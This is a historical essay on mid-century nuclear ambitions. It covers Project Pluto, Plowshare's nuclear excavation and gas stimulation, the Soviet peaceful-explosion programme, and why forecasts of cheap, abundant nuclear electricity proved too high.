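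Project Pluto does separate them. From 1957 the AEC's laboratory at Livermore, California, developed a reactor for a crewless cruise missile designed to fly at about three times the speed of sound. The engine was a ramjet, which has no compressor or turbine and relies on the missile's own speed to compress the air. Because the missile needed no crew shield, the designers could make the reactor as large and powerful as the engine required. They used fuel elements of beryllium oxide, the heat-resistant ceramic that General Electric had also chosen for its last aircraft engine. The Tory II-C reactor ran in Nevada in May 1964 for about five minutes at roughly 500 megawatts, close to full flight conditions.

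Without a shield, a nuclear engine powerful enough for flight took about seven years to reach a successful ground test. The Pentagon still cancelled Pluto a few weeks later. Ballistic missiles reached their targets faster and were harder to intercept, and an unshielded reactor flying low would have irradiated the people beneath it, including people in allied countries along its route. There was also no obvious place to test it in flight.

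Interest in crewless nuclear aircraft has since returned. In October 2025, Russia announced that its Burevestnik cruise missile had flown 14,000 kilometres on nuclear power. No country has announced a nuclear-powered flight with people on board.

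## Why was digging with nuclear explosives abandoned?

A nuclear explosive for digging needs no shield, because everybody can leave before it goes off, and it has to work only once. It therefore avoids the difficulties that ruled out the atomic car and made the atomic aircraft so heavy. The AEC set up Project Plowshare in the summer of 1957 to find civil uses for nuclear explosions. Its engineers made large craters and a short ditch in the Nevada desert, and they freed natural gas from rock in New Mexico and Colorado. The Soviet Union went much further and set off 122 peaceful nuclear explosions. But nobody ever finished a canal or a harbour this way, and no country has set off a nuclear explosion for a civil purpose since 1988.

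### How an explosion digs

A nuclear explosion underground vaporises the rock around it, and the hot gas pushes the ground above into a dome. If the explosive lies at the right depth, the dome bursts and most of the earth lands outside the hole. If it lies too deep, the ground rises and falls back. In 1974, Soviet engineers in Siberia used a deeper explosion to make a mound for damming a river. They set off 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT, or about a ninth of the Hiroshima bomb) at about twice the usual depth for digging. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1996) reports that the ground rose 60 metres and then settled into a mound 10 metres high.

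The right depth in metres, d, depends on the yield in kilotons, W, roughly as

d = 50 × W^(1/3.4)

Crater size follows much the same rule, so a crater twice as deep takes between ten and eleven times the energy. But fusion fuel is cheap and a large explosive costs little more than a small one, so the cost of moving a cubic metre of rock falls as the explosions get bigger.

On 6 July 1962 the Sedan test set off a 104-kiloton explosion 194 metres below the Nevada desert. It threw out about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep. Digging a canal this way requires a row of overlapping craters, and in March 1968 the Buggy test produced such a row on a smaller scale. Five 1.1-kiloton explosives, placed 46 metres apart and detonated together, left a trench about 270 metres long, 90 metres wide and 24 metres deep.

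The saving depended on the explosions doing all the digging. Ernest Graves, an Army engineer on the canal project, recalls in *Engineer Memoirs* that the row of explosions had to leave a "clean ditch", deep enough for ships, with no work left for earth-moving machines. Vortman (1964) made that assumption in *Nuclear Excavation of a Sea-Level Isthmian Canal* when comparing nine routes across Central America. He estimated that explosives could cut excavation costs by as much as 90 per cent and total costs by about 65 per cent. He also listed slope stability among the uncertainties and called for considerable further experiments.

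In 1958 the AEC proposed Project Chariot, which would have demonstrated the method by blasting a harbour out of the coast of north-western Alaska, near the Inupiat village of Point Hope. The village council voted against the plan. Biologists hired by the AEC then showed that fallout from earlier bomb tests was passing from lichen to caribou and on to the people who ate them. Few Alaskan businesses wanted the harbour, because ice closes that coast for most of the year. The AEC dropped the plan in 1962. Chariot comes close to a pure acceptance failure, although the plan would have had more defenders if more businesses had wanted the harbour.

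### The canal study

The Panama Canal lifts ships through locks, which by the 1960s were too small for the largest ships. A canal at sea level would need no locks. Riots in January 1964 over American control of the Canal Zone gave Washington another reason to want a new route, and later that year Congress authorized the Atlantic-Pacific Interoceanic Canal Study Commission. According to *Deep Cut* (2020), a history of the unbuilt canal, the commission's five members had $17.5 million to spend and a deadline of June 1968, which Congress later moved to December 1970. The plan was to survey the ground in Panama and Colombia while the AEC carried out six test explosions in Nevada.

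*Status of the Interoceanic Canal Study*, by the commission's engineering agent, Groves, described the designs as of January 1970. Route 17, in eastern Panama, called for 250 explosives in 27 groups, each yielding between 1 and 11 megatons (a megaton is a thousand kilotons). Route 25, in Colombia, called for 150 explosives in 21 groups, with a total yield of 120 megatons, about 8,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The largest single charge on Route 17 was 3 megatons, which by the rule above would leave a crater about 270 metres deep. It had to be that big because the route crosses the Continental Divide at 299 metres.

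| Route | People to move | Ordinary digging | Explosions and related costs | Other construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, Nicaragua and Costa Rica | Over 250,000 | $0.1bn | $2.6bn | $0.8bn | $3.5bn |
| 17, eastern Panama | 40,000 | $1.8bn | $0.5bn | $0.6bn | $2.9bn |
| 25, Colombia | Up to 20,000 | $0.8bn | $0.4bn | $0.7bn | $1.9bn |
| 10, west of the existing canal | Not given | $2.2bn | None | $0.5bn | $2.7bn |
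| 14, along the existing canal | Not given | $2.3bn | None | $0.5bn | $2.8bn |

In 1964 planners had thought that Route 17 was the only route they could build for less than a billion dollars. Its estimated cost tripled because of the ground in the Chucunaque river valley. *Deep Cut* recounts that drilling there found clay shale along 32 kilometres, about half the route. This weak rock had already caused destructive landslides during the building of the first Panama Canal.

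The sides of a crater like Sedan's drop about one metre for every two metres across. Groves expected the shale to slide until its slopes were far flatter, perhaps one in fourteen on the higher ground. He thought explosives might at best produce slopes of one in eight, though nobody had yet demonstrated that they could. A cut 100 metres deep is 400 metres wide at the top if its sides slope at one in two, but 2.8 kilometres wide at one in fourteen, with seven times as much earth to remove.

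The commission consulted leading American specialists in soil mechanics, including Arthur Casagrande. They concluded that a nuclear crater in the clay shale would not be stable, and they would not support using explosives there. Graves thought a crater in the basalt of the Divide would probably stand, but the canal also had to cross the clay shale in the valley.

Machines would therefore have to dig the valley, at a cost of $1.8 billion. The rest of Route 17 would cost $1.1 billion, including $0.5 billion to blast through longer and higher stretches of hill. If explosives could have dug the valley for $0.5 billion too, the whole canal would have cost about $1.6 billion, about 40 per cent less than Route 10, the cheapest conventional canal. With machines digging the valley's shale, Route 17 would cost 7 per cent more than Route 10 and still require 250 nuclear explosions.

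The physicists at Livermore, who had developed the method, did not accept the engineers' conclusion. In March 1970 John Kelly, who ran the AEC's work on peaceful explosions, told the commission that Soviet scientists had found slopes in clay shale to be more stable after an explosion, because the blast squeezes water out of the clay. Raymond Hill, the commissioner who knew most about water engineering, replied that no nuclear crater was old enough to show how such slopes last. *Deep Cut* quotes him complaining after a visit to Livermore that much of what he heard there was "wishful thinking". A Soviet test the following year supported his doubts.

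Little of this reached the public. The commission had heard about the shale by March 1968, but it did not want Panama to know, because the prospect of a cheap nuclear canal strengthened the American position in treaty talks. President Johnson's public statement on that year's report mentioned the successful tests but left out the shale. Anyone relying on official announcements would have blamed testing delays, although the commission already had good reason to doubt its favourite route.

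### The treaty, the tests and the people on the route

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also caused real delays. It allows underground explosions only if they leave no radioactive debris outside the country's borders, and an explosion that digs a crater always releases some. About 20 per cent of the radioactivity escaped from one Soviet crater and 3.5 per cent from another. The AEC interpreted the treaty as permitting small amounts of debris to cross a border. But its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, testified during the ratification hearings that nobody could dig a canal through a small country with nuclear explosives without renegotiating the treaty.

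Fear of breaking the treaty also held up the experiments. The commission waited two years before Johnson allowed the first, the 2.3-kiloton Cabriolet, in January 1968, ahead of the Nevada grazing season. Buggy followed in March and Schooner, at 30 kilotons, in December. The fourth, Sturtevant, was planned at 170 kilotons, but the Nixon administration let the season for it pass in early 1970, shortly after a new law required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. Sedan therefore remained the largest American digging test, but the canal called for single charges 29 times as powerful. Groves said that without the missing tests he had no valid basis even for comparing the costs of nuclear and conventional routes.

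Nuclear digging would also have required moving the people who lived nearby. Graves recalls an estimate of at least 30,000 indigenous people in the area that the blasts, ground shock and fallout would have affected, and Groves put the population of the exclusion area at 40,000. Moving them would have cost about $140 million, a small part of the total, but Groves warned that the social and political consequences might make the project unacceptable to Panama. On the more settled Nicaraguan route, the costs associated with the explosions, mainly evacuation, would have come to $1.7 billion, nearly twice the cost of the nuclear digging itself.

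On 1 December 1970 the commission recommended a conventional canal on Route 10, at a cost of $2.88 billion, and found that nuclear excavation had not been proven technically feasible. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the commissioners thought they could probably overcome the political obstacles if the technology worked. This was optimistic, since Panama's ambassador had publicly rejected nuclear methods and the draft treaties of 1967 gave his country a veto over them. The commissioners had hoped to find nuclear excavation feasible, but at a meeting that July, Hill summed up their work by saying "we proved the opposite of what we expected".

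The main obstacle on Route 17 was the shale. Even with a new treaty and Panama's consent, it would have made a nuclear-dug canal more expensive than a conventional one. This was a physical problem, but engineers had to drill to discover it, whereas a calculation in 1964 could have settled the problem of the car's shield. But the engineers of the first canal had struggled with the same rock, and Vortman had named the slopes as a risk, so a careful forecaster would have waited for the drill cores before promising a saving of 65 per cent.

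Route 25 is harder to classify. It had no known shale and an apparent advantage of $0.8 billion over Route 10, but the treaty forbade the fallout, Colombian officials rejected nuclear methods, and nobody had tested explosions of the necessary size. Any one of these obstacles could have stopped the work.

The canal was not built by conventional methods either. The commission admitted that tolls could not quickly repay the cost, and owners of the new giant tankers already found it cheaper to sail around continents than to pay for canals. In 1971 a National Security Council memorandum concluded that defence and foreign policy no longer justified building one. A sea-level canal was uneconomic by any method, and cheap nuclear digging would have had to overcome that as well.

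Nuclear explosions small enough to use near towns saved little or no money, and those large enough to be cheap spread too much radioactivity. Groves could think of few future projects for the Army's engineers that would need more than 50 kilotons, and at 20 to 50 kilotons nuclear digging cost about as much as ordinary methods. The binding obstacle to general excavation was therefore economic. In *Summary of Nuclear-Excavation Applications*, Toman, writing from Livermore, conceded that no such project had been "brought to fruition", although he still considered the canal technically promising.

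### Blasting gas out of tight rock

Other Plowshare engineers kept their explosions well below the surface, where the treaty was much less of a problem. Much natural gas lies in rock so dense that the gas hardly flows into a well. A deep explosion leaves a cavity, and its roof then falls in. The column of rubble and the cracks around it collect gas from a far larger volume of rock than a drill hole can. The AEC and private companies tried this three times.

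| Test | Date | Yield | Depth | Increase in gas flow | Tritium in the first gas, microcuries per litre | Yearly dose from cooking with undiluted gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasbuggy, New Mexico | December 1967 | 29 kilotons | 1,292 m | 6–8 times | 0.7 | 0.9 millisievert |
| Rulison, Colorado | September 1969 | 40 kilotons | 2,568 m | 10–15 times | 0.175 | 0.23 millisievert |
| Rio Blanco, Colorado | May 1973 | Three of 33 kilotons | 1,780–2,039 m | 10–15 times | 0.028 | 0.04 millisievert |

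Most of these figures come from Nordyke. The doses in the last column are scaled up from an estimate he cites that gas with 0.01 microcuries per litre would add 0.013 millisievert a year in a kitchen without ventilation.

The explosions did release gas. Gasbuggy produced about 8 million cubic metres. The Department of Energy fact sheet *Rulison, Colorado, Site* (2022) gives 455 million cubic feet (13 million cubic metres) for Rulison over 107 days of testing. The problem was that the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Tritium replaces ordinary hydrogen in the gas molecules, so a filter cannot simply remove it.

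A household that cooked with undiluted gas from Gasbuggy would have received a radiation dose not far below that from natural sources, but no company would have sold the gas undiluted. *Plans to market Rulison gas disclosed*, a trade report, describes a plan for Rulison to meet 5 to 8 per cent of a local distributor's needs. Dilution would have reduced the dose to between 0.01 and 0.02 millisievert a year, around one per cent of natural exposure. The same report noted that no existing regulations directly covered the sale of such gas.

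The economics were less reassuring than the doses. The scheme's estimated wellhead price was 40 to 50 cents per thousand cubic feet, compared with as much as $1.20 for other supplies. At that price, the gas from the 107 days of testing was worth about $200,000, and the well's entire reserve of 6 billion cubic feet would have brought in $2.4 to $3 million over some sixteen years. From that revenue, a company would have had to pay for a hole two and a half kilometres deep, a nuclear explosive and all the safety work. Developing the technique had cost more than $33 million by mid-1973, according to GAO. After Gasbuggy, the government raised the industry's share of the field costs from half to 90 per cent, which Nordyke writes significantly discouraged companies from taking part.

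GAO also quoted an estimate that 300 trillion cubic feet of gas, more than twelve times the country's annual production, might come from tight rock. If each well held as much as Rulison's, recovering it all would take 50,000 wells, each with at least one nuclear explosion. The gas estimate applied equally to a rival method, massive hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock by pumping in fluid under pressure. Hydraulically fractured wells now supply most American natural gas.

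Coloradans tried to stop the tests before it was clear which method was cheaper. Richard Lamm, then a state legislator, went to federal court to block Rulison and the tests after it, and The Colorado Sun reports that he lost every round. *The Project Rulison Decision* records conflicting expert opinions from the dispute over burning off the Rulison gas. One expert told the court that the AEC could not predict where the tritium would go without a four-year, $4 million study, while the government's expert said the amount was insignificant. On the same day in November 1974, voters elected Lamm governor and amended the state constitution to forbid any nuclear explosion in Colorado without statewide voter approval. Plowshare ended in 1977. The Department of Energy still monitors gas wells near Rulison because some tritium probably remains underground.

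On the American evidence alone, the technique seems to have been abandoned because the public wouldn't accept it. It worked and the expected radiation doses were small, but the people living above the gas refused it. The price of natural gas rose about tenfold in the following decade, which might have made the technique profitable. But the public refused it before any company had tried to make a profit, so the American case can't settle whether it would have been. The Soviet Union provides a comparison, because the public there had hardly any say.

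### The Soviet programme

The Soviet programme ran in secret from 1965 to 1988, and people who lived near the explosions seldom knew their purpose. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from the ministry that carried out the explosions, so the reported successes in particular call for some caution.

| Use | Explosions | Result | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic sounding of the deep crust | 39 | Profiles down to 200–300 km | Routine from 1971 |
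| Storage cavities in salt | 25 | In use at three gas fields; at least six cavities leaked | Routine, with growing problems |
| Raising oil and gas output | 21 | Oil up 40–80 per cent; gas up more than 20 times at one field | Never on an industrial scale |
| Digging reservoirs, a canal and dams | 10 | One lasting reservoir; the canal test failed | Dropped after 1974 |
| Closing runaway gas wells | 5 | Four closed | Last attempt in 1981 |
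| Disposal of industrial waste | 2 | Both sites worked for years | Not repeated |
| Breaking ore | 2 | About 400,000 tons of ore removed | Not repeated |
| Heavy elements and other experiments | 18 | Research | Ended with the programme |

The most striking success was at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan, where a gas well had burned for almost three years and was losing 12 million cubic metres of gas a day. In September 1966 engineers set off a 30-kiloton nuclear explosive near the well, about 1,500 metres down. The shock squeezed the hole shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later.

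Seismic sounding became routine for similar reasons. Three or four explosions were enough to study the crust along a line of up to 4,000 kilometres, mostly through empty country, and they produced information, which tritium could not contaminate. There were still accidents. Before a shot called Kraton-3 in August 1978, drilling or sealing the hole had melted some of the permafrost beside it. The seal failed when the explosive went off, and radioactivity drifted more than 150 kilometres across forest and tundra.

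Creating underground storage cavities took more explosions and caused more problems. Cavities in salt held gas condensate, a valuable liquid fuel, more cheaply than corrosion-resistant surface tanks. But near Astrakhan, several empty cavities shrank by up to 40 per cent, and water got into five of them, where it could dissolve the radioactive salt at the bottom.

Soviet digging began in January 1965 with the Chagan explosion, which used 140 kilotons to make a crater in a Kazakh river bed. The resulting reservoirs still water cattle. The larger aim was a canal to carry water from the Arctic-flowing Pechora river into the Kama and on to the shrinking Caspian Sea. Planners wanted to blast the central 65 kilometres with several hundred nuclear explosives, and expected this to cut the cost to between a third and a half of what it would otherwise be.

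Like Route 17, the Pechora–Kama route was part hard rock and part weak ground. In early 1971 the engineers tested the weak part, 35 kilometres of waterlogged sediment, with a row of three 15-kiloton explosives. The test, Taiga, left a trench 700 metres long and 340 metres wide, but only 10 to 15 metres deep, because the sides slid in until they sloped at 8 to 10 degrees. That is about one in six or seven, close to what Groves had feared for the shale in Panama. Taiga removed much of the reason for believing what Soviet scientists had told Kelly, though it did not directly disprove it, because the sediment was not clay shale.

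The United States and Sweden detected debris from Taiga and protested that the explosion broke the test ban treaty. Soviet negotiators tried for years to agree on a looser interpretation of the treaty that would permit the canal, but failed. Academics and officials then turned against the diversion of northern rivers itself, and by the mid-1980s the government had largely abandoned the plan.

Soviet engineers could dig without facing voters or lawsuits, and they stopped at the same point as the Americans. This is good evidence that public opposition did not prevent nuclear canals. It does not show whether weak ground or the treaty did, because both countries faced both. In each case, weak ground alone was enough to remove much of the expected saving.

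The comparison with the Soviet programme also changes the explanation for why gas stimulation was abandoned. At the Neva field in Siberia, explosions raised the flow of gas more than twentyfold, a better result than any in the United States, yet the Soviet Union never adopted the method widely. Nordyke suggests that it needed too many explosions to make a difference nationally and that the public would not accept a radioactive product. The first reason is convincing, but the second fits poorly with his own account of a secret programme. Contamination did cause some trouble, however, as refineries near Perm refused oil from one of the treated fields. Gas stimulation is therefore best recorded as having faced several obstacles. A lack of public acceptance stopped it in Colorado, but its failure to spread in the Soviet Union suggests that acceptance alone would not have made it an industry.

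Arms control ended the uses that had become routine, largely regardless of how well they worked. Any nuclear explosion can provide information about weapons, so a complete ban on weapons tests cannot easily make an exception for peaceful explosions. The Soviet Union stopped both kinds when it suspended testing in 1989. China held out for an exception in the negotiations over the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty but gave way in June 1996, and the treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. For seismic sounding, the binding obstacle was therefore regulatory. The ban may not have prevented much further use, because all but about ten of the 122 explosions had taken place by mid-1985, although an earlier pause in testing, in 1985 and 1986, accounts for part of the decline.

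## How wrong were the forecasts of cheap and abundant nuclear electricity?

Nuclear power stations did not face the obstacles that stopped the other projects, because a building can carry a shield of any weight and the test ban treaties do not apply to reactors. By 2000 nuclear plants were producing a fifth of America's electricity. The forecasters were right that the technology would work, but they overestimated how cheap and common it would be. The famous forecast about price was badly wrong, but few specialists had believed it. Specialists did believe the projections of how many plants the country would build, and the AEC's 1972 figures for the year 2000 were 8 to 15 times too high.

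### "Too cheap to meter"

On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the AEC, told the National Association of Science Writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same sentence he looked forward to an end to great famines, fast travel with very little danger, and much longer lives.

Customers still pay for electricity that is too cheap to meter, but they pay a flat fee. This makes sense for the supplier if an extra unit costs so little to provide that measuring it is not worth the trouble. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* compares the idea to an internet subscription, which offers unlimited use for a low monthly fee. Strauss himself compared it to water, which many American homes then received without a meter.

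Strauss did not name the source of this power, and the nuclear industry later argued that he meant fusion. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, made the fullest case in 1980, citing Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer. Strauss championed the AEC's fusion programme, Project Sherwood, which was still secret in 1954, so on this account he could only hint at it. In 2003 Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, complained that the quotation had plagued the industry and said that Strauss had been talking about fusion.

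The surviving documents suggest that Strauss meant fission. Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, reports in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found nothing in Strauss's papers at the Herbert Hoover Presidential Library to suggest that he was alluding to fusion. Strauss's staff had proposed topics for the speech from the civilian reactor programme, including the Shippingport plant and the new Atomic Energy Act. Shortly before the "too cheap to meter" sentence, Strauss quoted the head of the AEC's reactor division, who expected industrial atomic power in 5 to 15 years.

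A few days later, reporters on *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He answered that his children and grandchildren would have power too cheap to be metered, and that this might happen soon. In August 1955, when he could discuss fusion openly, he called it a very long-range prospect and stressed the word "very". Secrecy could explain why Strauss avoided the word fusion in his speech, but not why he repeated the promise when asked about fission.

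Strauss was speaking only for himself. He told the science writers that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions", but that as a private person he felt no such inhibition. Months earlier, the AEC had told Congress only that the cost of reactors might come down to about that of conventional plants. James Ramey, later an AEC commissioner, said that nobody took Strauss's statement very seriously.

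William Laurence, the Pulitzer Prize-winning science reporter of the *New York Times*, featured Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter" in articles and a book. He expected nuclear fuel to become so cheap within a decade that only hydroelectric power, which needs no fuel, could compete. But even utilities with hydroelectric dams generally continued to meter their customers' electricity, which undermines Strauss's promise.

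Strauss said he hoped to live to see unmetered power. He died in 1974, soon after electricity prices had begun to rise. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, records that the average price, adjusted for inflation, fell for twenty years and then rose by about 4 per cent a year from 1970 to 1982. The total increase was about 60 per cent, partly because of higher coal and oil prices.

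### What free fuel would save

The power industry objected to Strauss's phrase straight away. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The editors of the trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make it harder for companies to explain their charges.

A rough calculation supports them. In the mid-1950s a coal-fired station burned about a pound of coal per kilowatt-hour, which cost 0.3 cents at about six dollars a ton. Households paid around 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, so fuel accounted for about 11 per cent of the price, or 12 per cent after allowing for electricity lost in the wires.

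The table applies that share to a monthly bill of ten dollars. The other three amounts are illustrative round numbers, because the division varied by company.

| Part of the bill | Coal-fired station | Fuel costs nothing | Fuel and station cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | $1.20 | $0 | $0 |
| Building and running the power station | $3.60 | $3.60 | $0 |
| Transmission lines and local wires | $3.70 | $3.70 | $3.70 |
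| Meters, billing and office costs | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Total | $10.00 | $8.80 | $5.20 |

Free fuel would have reduced the bill by an eighth. Even a power station that cost nothing to build, run or fuel would have left the household paying more than half of what it paid before. If a nuclear station costs a third more to build and run than a coal-fired one, the extra $1.20 cancels out the saving from free fuel. Nuclear fuel is not free either, because somebody has to mine the uranium, enrich it and make it into fuel elements.

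Abolishing the meters would have saved part of the $1.50 but raised other costs. Customers who pay a flat fee have little reason to switch anything off, and heavier use at peak hours requires more power stations and thicker wires, which are the largest costs in the bill. New York City had the same problem with unmetered water and introduced meters to reduce consumption.

Figures from 1966, the industry's most hopeful year, lead to a similar result. That year the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large federal utility, estimated that a plant at its Browns Ferry site in Alabama would produce electricity for 0.24 cents per kilowatt-hour if it were nuclear and 0.29 cents if it burned coal, according to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. That 17 per cent saving would matter a great deal to a utility choosing a plant, but the average American household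 paid about 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the difference came to about 2 per cent of its bill. By June 1967 TVA described the relative cost of nuclear and coal as "about a standoff".

### The projections for 1980

The AEC's forecasts of nuclear capacity are a better test of expert judgement than Strauss's remark, because they were official, were revised every year or two, and drew on the best information available. Between 1962 and 1967 the AEC issued four projections of American nuclear capacity in 1980. The outcomes in the table are official Department of Energy statistics from the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Power Plant Operations, 1957-2011*.

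| Projection made in | Expected capacity in 1980 | Compared with the actual 51.8 GW | Year capacity reached the lowest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 GW | 23% too low | 1976 |
| 1964 | 60–90 GW | 16–74% too high | 1982 |
| 1966 | 80–110 GW | 54–112% too high | 1986 |
| 1967 | 120–170 GW | 132–228% too high | Never |

The cautious figure from 1962 missed by 12 GW. The bottom of the 1964 range was slightly closer, but its midpoint was much further off. Both ranges from the order boom of 1966 and 1967 missed by far more. In 1967 the AEC thought capacity in 1980 would most likely be about 150 GW, nearly three times the actual figure. American nuclear capacity has never reached the 120 GW that the agency gave as its minimum for that year.

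The AEC's forecasts became less accurate as its information seemed to improve. In 1962 the United States had 0.7 GW of nuclear capacity and few orders. By October 1967 it had 16 operable plants, 17 under construction, 39 on order and 15 more that utilities had announced, with a combined capacity of 58 GW. The AEC raised its projections as the orders arrived, and *Resources* observed that the high end of each range tended to become the low end of the next. But the orders showed only that utilities believed the manufacturers' cost estimates, which were still untested for the large new plants.

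A forecast that utilities would finish only the 58 GW of plants on the list by 1980 would have been just 13 per cent too high. This accuracy is partly luck, because utilities cancelled some of those plants and completed others that they ordered later. To reach 150 GW, they would have had to order and finish another 92 GW within thirteen years.

Utilities did place those orders, and placed even more than the AEC needed. According to Invention & Technology, they ordered 126 reactors with a capacity of 145 GW from 1970 to 1974, not counting those they had already cancelled. But many of the plants were late, and by the early 1980s utilities had cancelled about 110 of the 246 GW they had ordered. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Generating Units* lists 259 reactors ordered in all. In 2011, 104 of them were operable and 28 had shut down for good, so only about half had ever run.

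Readers in 1967 had reasons to doubt the higher projections. The magazine Resources pointed out that there was too little operating experience to confirm the cost estimates, that quoted equipment prices had risen by perhaps 30 per cent since 1966, and that General Electric was losing money on its early fixed-price plants. Utilities were also spending heavily on new plant of every kind during a national investment boom that might not last. The magazine offered no lower forecast of its own, but still called the growth of nuclear power sizable.

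Some pessimistic forecasts were also wrong. In 1967 a Soviet deputy prime minister, V. Kirillin, reportedly said that his country would build no more nuclear power stations because they could not compete with ordinary ones. At the start of 1979 the Soviet Union had 28 reactors with a total capacity of 8.6 GW. American capacity grew nineteenfold between 1967 and 1980, even though it fell short of the AEC's exaggerated forecasts.

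### The projections for 2000

Errors were much larger over longer periods. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994) cites a 1972 AEC forecast that the country would have between 825 and 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, up from 14.5 GW in 1972. *Nuclear Power Development* (Krymm and Charpentier, 1980), written by two staff members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives global projections for 1985 and 2000 that draw on a large international study of nuclear fuel.

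| Forecaster | Quantity | Projection | Outcome | Projection divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | US capacity in 2000 | 825–1,500 GW | 97.9 GW | 8.4–15.3 |
| AEC, 1973 | US reactors in 2000 | 1,000 | 104 | 9.6 |
| Krymm and Charpentier, 1980 | World capacity in 1985 | 289–353 GW | About 250 GW | 1.2–1.4 |
| Krymm and Charpentier, 1980 | World capacity in 2000 | 1,030–1,650 GW | About 350 GW | 2.9–4.7 |

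Capacity is an imperfect measure of how much electricity the plants produced, because American reactors ran at an average of 56 per cent of their full output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000. Between 1990 and 2000, capacity fell slightly but output rose by 31 per cent.

Krymm and Charpentier's forecast for 1985 was far more accurate than their forecast for 2000. The plants that would run by 1985 were already under construction, so the two could count them. For the longer term they relied on national objectives, so their figure for 2000 was largely a sum of governments' targets, which they acknowledged were constantly revised.

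Their own article contained evidence against it. Worldwide reactor orders had fallen from 52 in 1974 to 9 in 1978. Growing from 109 GW in 1978 to even 1,030 GW in 2000 would have required starting up an average of 42 GW of new reactors a year. Orders had exceeded that rate only in 1972, 1973 and 1974.

By the end of the 1970s, many utilities already had too many power stations and had no reason to order another, however cheap its electricity might be. Krymm and Charpentier attributed the drop in nuclear orders to human and political factors. Opposition to nuclear power was certainly growing. But they ruled out economics because nuclear plants still looked cheaper than oil-fired ones and, in most industrial countries, than coal-fired ones, and that comparison does not show whether a utility needed a new plant at all.

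### Slower demand and a smaller nuclear share

The 1972 projection was far too high both on total generating capacity and on the nuclear share of it.

American generating capacity grew from 102 GW in 1955 to 480 GW in 1975, or about 8 per cent a year. Demand for electricity rose by 7.1 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double every ten years. In the early 1970s, most utilities forecast demand by extending that trend. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* notes that their forecasts took no account of economic growth or of how customers respond to prices.

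Oil prices rose sharply in the autumn of 1973, and a recession followed. Electricity prices also rose, and demand for power grew by only 2.6 per cent a year from 1973 to 1982, a rate that would double it in 27 years. Figures from the Energy Information Administration imply that total generation grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1975 to 2000.

Over 25 years the difference is enormous. At 7 per cent a year, the 480 GW of 1975 would have become

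480 × 1.07^25 ≈ 2,600 GW

by 2000. At 2 per cent it would have become about 790 GW, and at 3 per cent about 1,000 GW. The actual total was about 810 GW, because the existing stations also ran for more hours. The table uses these totals to separate the two errors.

| Case, for the year 2000 | Total US capacity | Nuclear share of capacity | Nuclear capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 projection, low | 2,600 GW | 32% | 825 GW |
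| 1972 projection, high | 2,600 GW | 58% | 1,500 GW |
| Low projection, corrected for demand | 810 GW | 32% | 260 GW |
| High projection, corrected for demand | 810 GW | 58% | 470 GW |
| Actual | 810 GW | 12% | 98 GW |

Overestimating demand made the projection 3.2 times too high, and overestimating the nuclear share multiplied the error by another 2.6 to 4.8. On this calculation, each accounts for roughly half of the miss. The AEC may not have assumed exactly 7 per cent growth, and if it assumed less, the nuclear share would account for more of the miss. At 6 per cent, demand would account for a factor of 2.5 and the nuclear share for a factor of 3.3 to 6.

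This simple division probably understates the importance of demand. When demand grows slowly, utilities keep their existing stations and stop building new ones, and nearly all of the projected reactors were new. Demand growth of 7 per cent would have required about 2,100 GW of additional capacity of all kinds between 1975 and 2000, but the country added about 330 GW. Nuclear plants made up 18 per cent of those additions, compared with 37 to 69 per cent in the projection. Measured by additions, the projection was too high by a factor of 6.4 for demand and 2 to 3.7 for the nuclear share. The true factor for demand is below 6.4 because the estimate leaves out new stations that replaced old ones.

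The two errors were also connected, because slow growth in demand reduced the nuclear share of electricity as well as the total. Utilities had ordered plants years in advance to meet demand that did not develop. Their spare capacity above peak demand rose from about 21 per cent in 1973 to a high of about 37 per cent, and they had to decide which unfinished plants to abandon. From 1972 to 1983 they cancelled more than 100 nuclear units, over twice the number of coal-fired units, mainly because nuclear plants had risen faster in cost and took longer to build.

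Part of the failure was a mistake about the American economy that had little to do with reactors. Utilities made the same mistake about power stations in general. In 1972 they overestimated total construction by 25 per cent for the late 1970s and by 60 per cent for the early 1980s. Even in 1977 they expected about 75 GW more capacity in 1982 than they actually had that year. After correcting for demand, the 1972 nuclear projection is still between 2.6 and 4.8 times too high, and the cost of the plants explains most of the remaining error.

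The world projection also overestimated electricity demand and nuclear power's share of it by similar factors. Krymm and Charpentier expected electricity consumption to grow by 5 to 6 per cent a year, from 7,600 terawatt-hours in 1978 to between 22,100 and 26,000 in 2000 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Actual consumption in 2000 was about 15,000, so their projection was 1.5 to 1.7 times the actual figure. They expected nuclear plants to supply 26 to 35 per cent of the total, which was 1.6 to 2.1 times the actual share of about a sixth.

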